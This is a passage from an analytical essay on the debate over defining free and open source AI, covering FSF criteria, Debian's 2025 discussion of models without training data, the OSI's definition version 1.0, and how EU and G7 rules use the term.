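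In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum, a participant speaking for the OSI called this a "remarkable statement". They took it as an admission that some systems are unfree but ethically acceptable, and concluded that the two organisations nearly agreed. Both organisations do accept that people may sometimes use such systems, but the dispute over the definition is about what to call them, and on that they disagree.

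The FSF was less sure of its answer a few months later. In *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, a talk at the 2025 FOSDEM conference, Siewicz and Kooyman listed as an open question whether it is moral to use a system whose training data is unavailable. A listener raised the case of software that detects images of child sexual abuse, whose developers could hardly publish the images they trained it on. The speakers said that a nonfree system might be justifiable there, but that they were still undecided. They were firmer that such a system should not be called free. They thought that a strict criterion would push developers to find ways of protecting privacy without closing their data, and that exceptions would make it too easy to stop looking.

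On this view, the fault in Zacchiroli's example is in the country's procurement rule. The government could keep its preference for open source and add an exception, under the FSF's conditions, for vital systems whose data nobody can release. Officials would then have to decide which systems are vital and which suppliers are honest about their data, and many suppliers would want to qualify. But a definition that admits closed data has the same problem, because if developers must share data whenever the law allows, as the OSI says, somebody has to judge whether they could have shared them.

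Version 1.0 might not make the life-saving system available either. It requires developers to publish the weights, which can retain parts of the training data. Another LWN commenter, paulj, discussed a model that can only output the name of a disease. He would not bet on its weights being safe to distribute, because somebody might one day extract patients' data from them. A hospital that shared this worry would keep the weights closed, and its system would fail both the current definition and the stricter one.

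### Debian's proposal to exclude models without data

Debian had to consider a rule of this kind in 2025. On 2 February Mo Zhou circulated a draft resolution with competing options. Option A required the full training dataset for a model to count as free software. Option B would also accept models that have a free licence but lack free training data, which the draft called "Toxic Candy" (*[draft] need your help on the AI-DFSG general resolution prepration* (2025)).

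Zacchiroli replied that option A was his "favorite one at the moment". In *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?* he asked how Debian would carry it out, and stressed that his questions were not arguments against it. He imagined a photo manager with an image classification model of about one gigabyte, trained on ten gigabytes of data. Its developers would probably not include the dataset in their releases. Debian could add the dataset to the source package, package it separately, set up special storage, or rely on a website outside its control.

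He also asked when Debian should retrain such a model:

- If Debian never retrained, users would have to trust that the published data had really produced the weights. He thought this unacceptable where retraining was feasible.
- Retraining every time Debian built the package would be expensive and would need machines with graphics processors, but it appealed to him. It would probably lead Debian to keep datasets in separate packages.
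- Retraining occasionally, perhaps once per release, would be a compromise. Debian already treats some compilers this way, rebuilding them from scratch only when a developer has a reason to.

Retraining a model usually would not produce an identical file, so Debian could not verify the model by comparing the original and retrained files bit for bit, as it does with much of its software.

Mo Zhou formally proposed the resolution on 19 April, and eight developers seconded it. Its only option was to treat models released without their original training data or training program as failing the DFSG. That would keep them out of "main", the part of the archive that Debian considers free. The proposal left open whether the "non-free" section could accept them. According to an appendix on Debian's website, some of these models might satisfy version 1.0 of the OSAID. In the thread on the proposal,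 a developer asked how many packages already in main would break the new rule, since Debian was in the final freeze before a stable release.

The proposal was also unclear about data that people can read but not freely reuse. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025) pointed out that Debian could not put such data in main, and that the proposal did not settle whether a model trained on them could go there. Ian Jackson, a Debian developer, read the proposal as requiring the training data to be in main too. Zacchiroli had not assumed this in his February questions, where he listed outside hosting as a possibility.

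### Code that people can rewrite

In early May, the discussion turned to models whose makers no longer had the training data. Russ Allbery was wary of making an exception for them, because developers might delete data on purpose to qualify. Zacchiroli agreed, but asked about developers who want to distribute their data but cannot because the licensing is unclear. He then said that he considered non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code.

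He reasoned that activists with enough developers can write a free replacement for non-free code, which is how the GNU Project began. But some data is impossible to recreate and release under a free licence, "no matter how many resources you have". He therefore hesitated to give up freely licensed models trained on non-free data, because they let free software benefit from material it could not otherwise use.

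This is a good argument about whom to blame and what a boycott can achieve. If Debian refuses a non-free program, somebody may write a free one, whereas refusing a model trained on patients' records won't open the records. But the argument covers only irreplaceable data, and he claimed only that "there are cases" of this. It also doesn't help a user who wants to study or change the model. That user is worse off than one with a non-free program, because no volunteer can supply the missing data.

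Allbery accepted the ethical comparison but rejected the consequence for Debian. He conceded that his remark about deliberate deletion had been partly rhetorical and that there was a "VAST excluded middle". He said most developers who discard data probably do so because the files are too large to manage and can be collected again from the web. If the purpose of requiring source code is to put users on an equal footing with the original developers, he said, that purpose is already met in these cases, because the developers don't have the data either. But Allbery also wanted transparency and the ability to audit software, and for those purposes the reason the data are missing doesn't matter.

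A company that deletes its dataset may also be doing so only to comply with copyright law, since the EU limits the keeping of copies made for data mining. According to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), a separate exception lets universities and other research organisations keep their copies to verify results, though they may still have no right to publish them.

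Allbery thought that developers who have the training data but not the right to share them did nothing wrong. Debian often comes across programs with parts under unclear licences and leaves them out of main without accusing anyone. He considered a model trained on non-free data "definitionally non-free". Debian's users could still get it elsewhere, so he saw no need for Debian to host it.

### The spam filter

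Two rival drafts would have admitted some models without their data. Sam Hartman's draft allowed a model to count as its own preferred form if people could modify it in practice. The other, titled "Training data is not source code", relied on data information, as the OSAID does. Zacchiroli thought the general idea behind them was similar and asked how they compared.

Hartman answered in *Draft: Proposal Alternative: Traning data is not source code* (2025). He said the other draft dealt better with data that nobody may distribute, while his own allowed developers to be sloppier about documentation. He disliked the OSAID's demand for detailed information because it sounded to him like a minimum standard of quality, and Debian does not call a program non-free just because its build instructions are full of mistakes.

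His main example was a spam filter, which learns from both unwanted and legitimate emails. The senders own the copyright in their messages, and spammers have no interest in licensing theirs to help people block them. A filter trained only on freely licensed email would work much less well. Debian had rejected many individual programs because of their licences, but Hartman believed that it had never before ruled out a whole type of software. When Allbery said that such a filter could not be free software, Hartman responded that, in that case, "software freedom is wrong".

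The spam filter is a better test than the life-saving system because it is an ordinary program that many Debian users want, and the example doesn't depend on a hypothetical law. It also fits Zacchiroli's distinction, since free software developers could collect any amount of new spam and still be unable to license it. Allbery's answer would keep the filter available outside main, but Hartman objected to the stigma of the name "non-free" and said he would be content with a new archive section for models.

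Hartman found too little support to put either draft to a vote. Mo Zhou then withdrew the original proposal, and Debian records no vote on the resolution. The discussion took place on Debian's voting list, which has 209 messages for that May, including some on other subjects (Debian, 2025).

A vote in August 2026 did not settle the question, because it was about whether people may use language models when they contribute to Debian, and the proposal for a ban expressly left out AI-related software. Zacchiroli seconded a proposal to allow AI-assisted contributions if contributors disclose substantial use and take full responsibility for the result. None of its conditions concerns whether the assistant's training data is open.

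### "Better than nothing"

Zacchiroli bases his defence of version 1.0 on the state of the market, which he summed up in his talk as "It sucks". In November 2024, he wrote on LWN, under the username zack, that the OSAID was "better than nothing, given the current state of the AI industry", and predicted that it would "play a positive role in upcoming regulations".

He had given a concrete example of the comparison for Debian a few days earlier, in his exchange with Jonathan Carter. For Llama to comply with the definition, Meta would have to remove the restrictions in its licence and release its entire training pipeline, which it had kept closed. Zacchiroli thought this would be good for the world even if Meta never published the data. According to the OSI's slides for its *2025 affiliates town hall*, none of the top commercial releases met the definition, which supports his view that it is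 strict.

The tone of the debate also dismayed him. Posting as zack (2024) in *Don't get all the hate*, he replied to a commenter who complained that people now treat anyone who disagrees with them as an enemy. He wrote that "Meta & friends" were enjoying the fight while telling regulators that their idea of open source AI was the real one.

lmb agreed that the definition was better than nothing, and that companies were calling systems open that would never meet it. But lmb denied that critics should therefore keep quiet. The OSI had chosen a single, sweeping term and presented itself as the authority on it, so people were entitled to judge the result by that standard and to ask about its motives. lmb also thought that the definition would affect regulation, and expected the effect to be bad, because companies could tell regulators that the OSI itself did not require them to open their data.

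This answer partly misses Zacchiroli's point. He had called the disagreements legitimate and objected to "this way of debating" them. Two days later he told lmb that he completely agreed about the need for nuance. But lmb is right that criticism does not help Meta merely because Meta enjoys it. Llama fails both the OSAID and the stricter definitions the critics wanted.

Bradley Kühn of Software Freedom Conservancy made the more serious objection that a bad definition may be worse than none. The OSI published the Open Source Definition after people had used and discussed free software for more than a decade, but in 2024 it had only a handful of language models to study. Once companies rely on version 1.0, Kühn argued, the OSI will find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems no longer qualify. He wanted the OSI to reissue the text as "recommendations", and announced that he would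 run for its board on that single issue. Like Karsten Wade, he noted that the OSI has no trademark it could use to restrain companies such as Meta.

Kühn and Zacchiroli are both unsure whether respecting users' rights requires free, public training data. Kühn saw this uncertainty as a reason to wait, but Zacchiroli, who had quoted Kühn's admission of it on LWN, saw it as a reason not to condemn the OSAID outright. He also feared that companies would define "open source AI" themselves in the meantime. The OSI has called version 1.0 a "conversation starter" and planned to fix major issues by the end of 2026. That plan answers Kühn only if the OSI is willing to exclude systems it has already accepted.

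### What regulators have done with the term

The prediction about regulation has come partly true. The European Union had a reason to define open source AI because its AI Act gives such systems lighter obligations. Maffulli told The New Stack in September 2024 (*Why Open Source AI Has No Meaning*) that this was "another driver" for Mark Zuckerberg to associate Meta with the term.

But the EU adopted the Act months before the OSI finished version 1.0, and it contains its own test. A participant in *Training data access* had quoted the test from a December 2023 compromise text, and the final wording is very similar. To pass, a general-purpose model needs a free and open source licence, and its developer must publish the weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish the training data or the training code, so a model can pass the test and fail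 the OSAID.

The EU AI Act's exemptions for open source AI offer developers limited benefit. As the commenter kleptog explained on LWN, open source developers must still publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright. The Act withdraws its exemptions only from particular groups, including high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, so kleptog's further claim that no product on the EU market could use them is too strong.

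In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It does not accept a licence as open source if it restricts a model to research or requires large companies to get separate permission, as Llama's does. The Commission thus sided with Zacchiroli against Meta on licences, but it reached that position by interpreting the Act and did not need the OSAID. The European test remains looser than the OSI's on data and training code.

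The G7's graded scheme of May 2026 is better evidence for his prediction because its "Open Source AI" tier closely follows the OSI's approach, although the scheme is not binding.

### Whether his positions fit together

Zacchiroli argued for a stronger rule and lost, but he can consistently prefer the weaker rule to none. His sympathy for developers who cannot share their data is also compatible with his wish to withhold the label from them. The FSF holds both of those views too.

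His remarks to Debian are harder to reconcile with his case against the OSI. In May 2025 he wrote of models that satisfy the DFSG although their training data do not. He also wrote that year that a model's preferred form for modification includes its dataset. If so, those models lack part of their source code, and Allbery is right to call them non-free. Option A, his favourite in February, would have excluded any model whose training data were not available under a free licence.

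Zacchiroli's suggestion that a model may have several "source codes" could resolve the conflict. Weights would be enough source for people who want to fine-tune, so Debian could accept a model without its training data while preferring one that included it. But the OSI could defend version 1.0 of its definition in the same way. Zacchiroli could still ask the OSI to tell users which kind of source they are getting, as his graded labels would have done, but he would have a weaker case for refusing the name "open source" to every model without open data.
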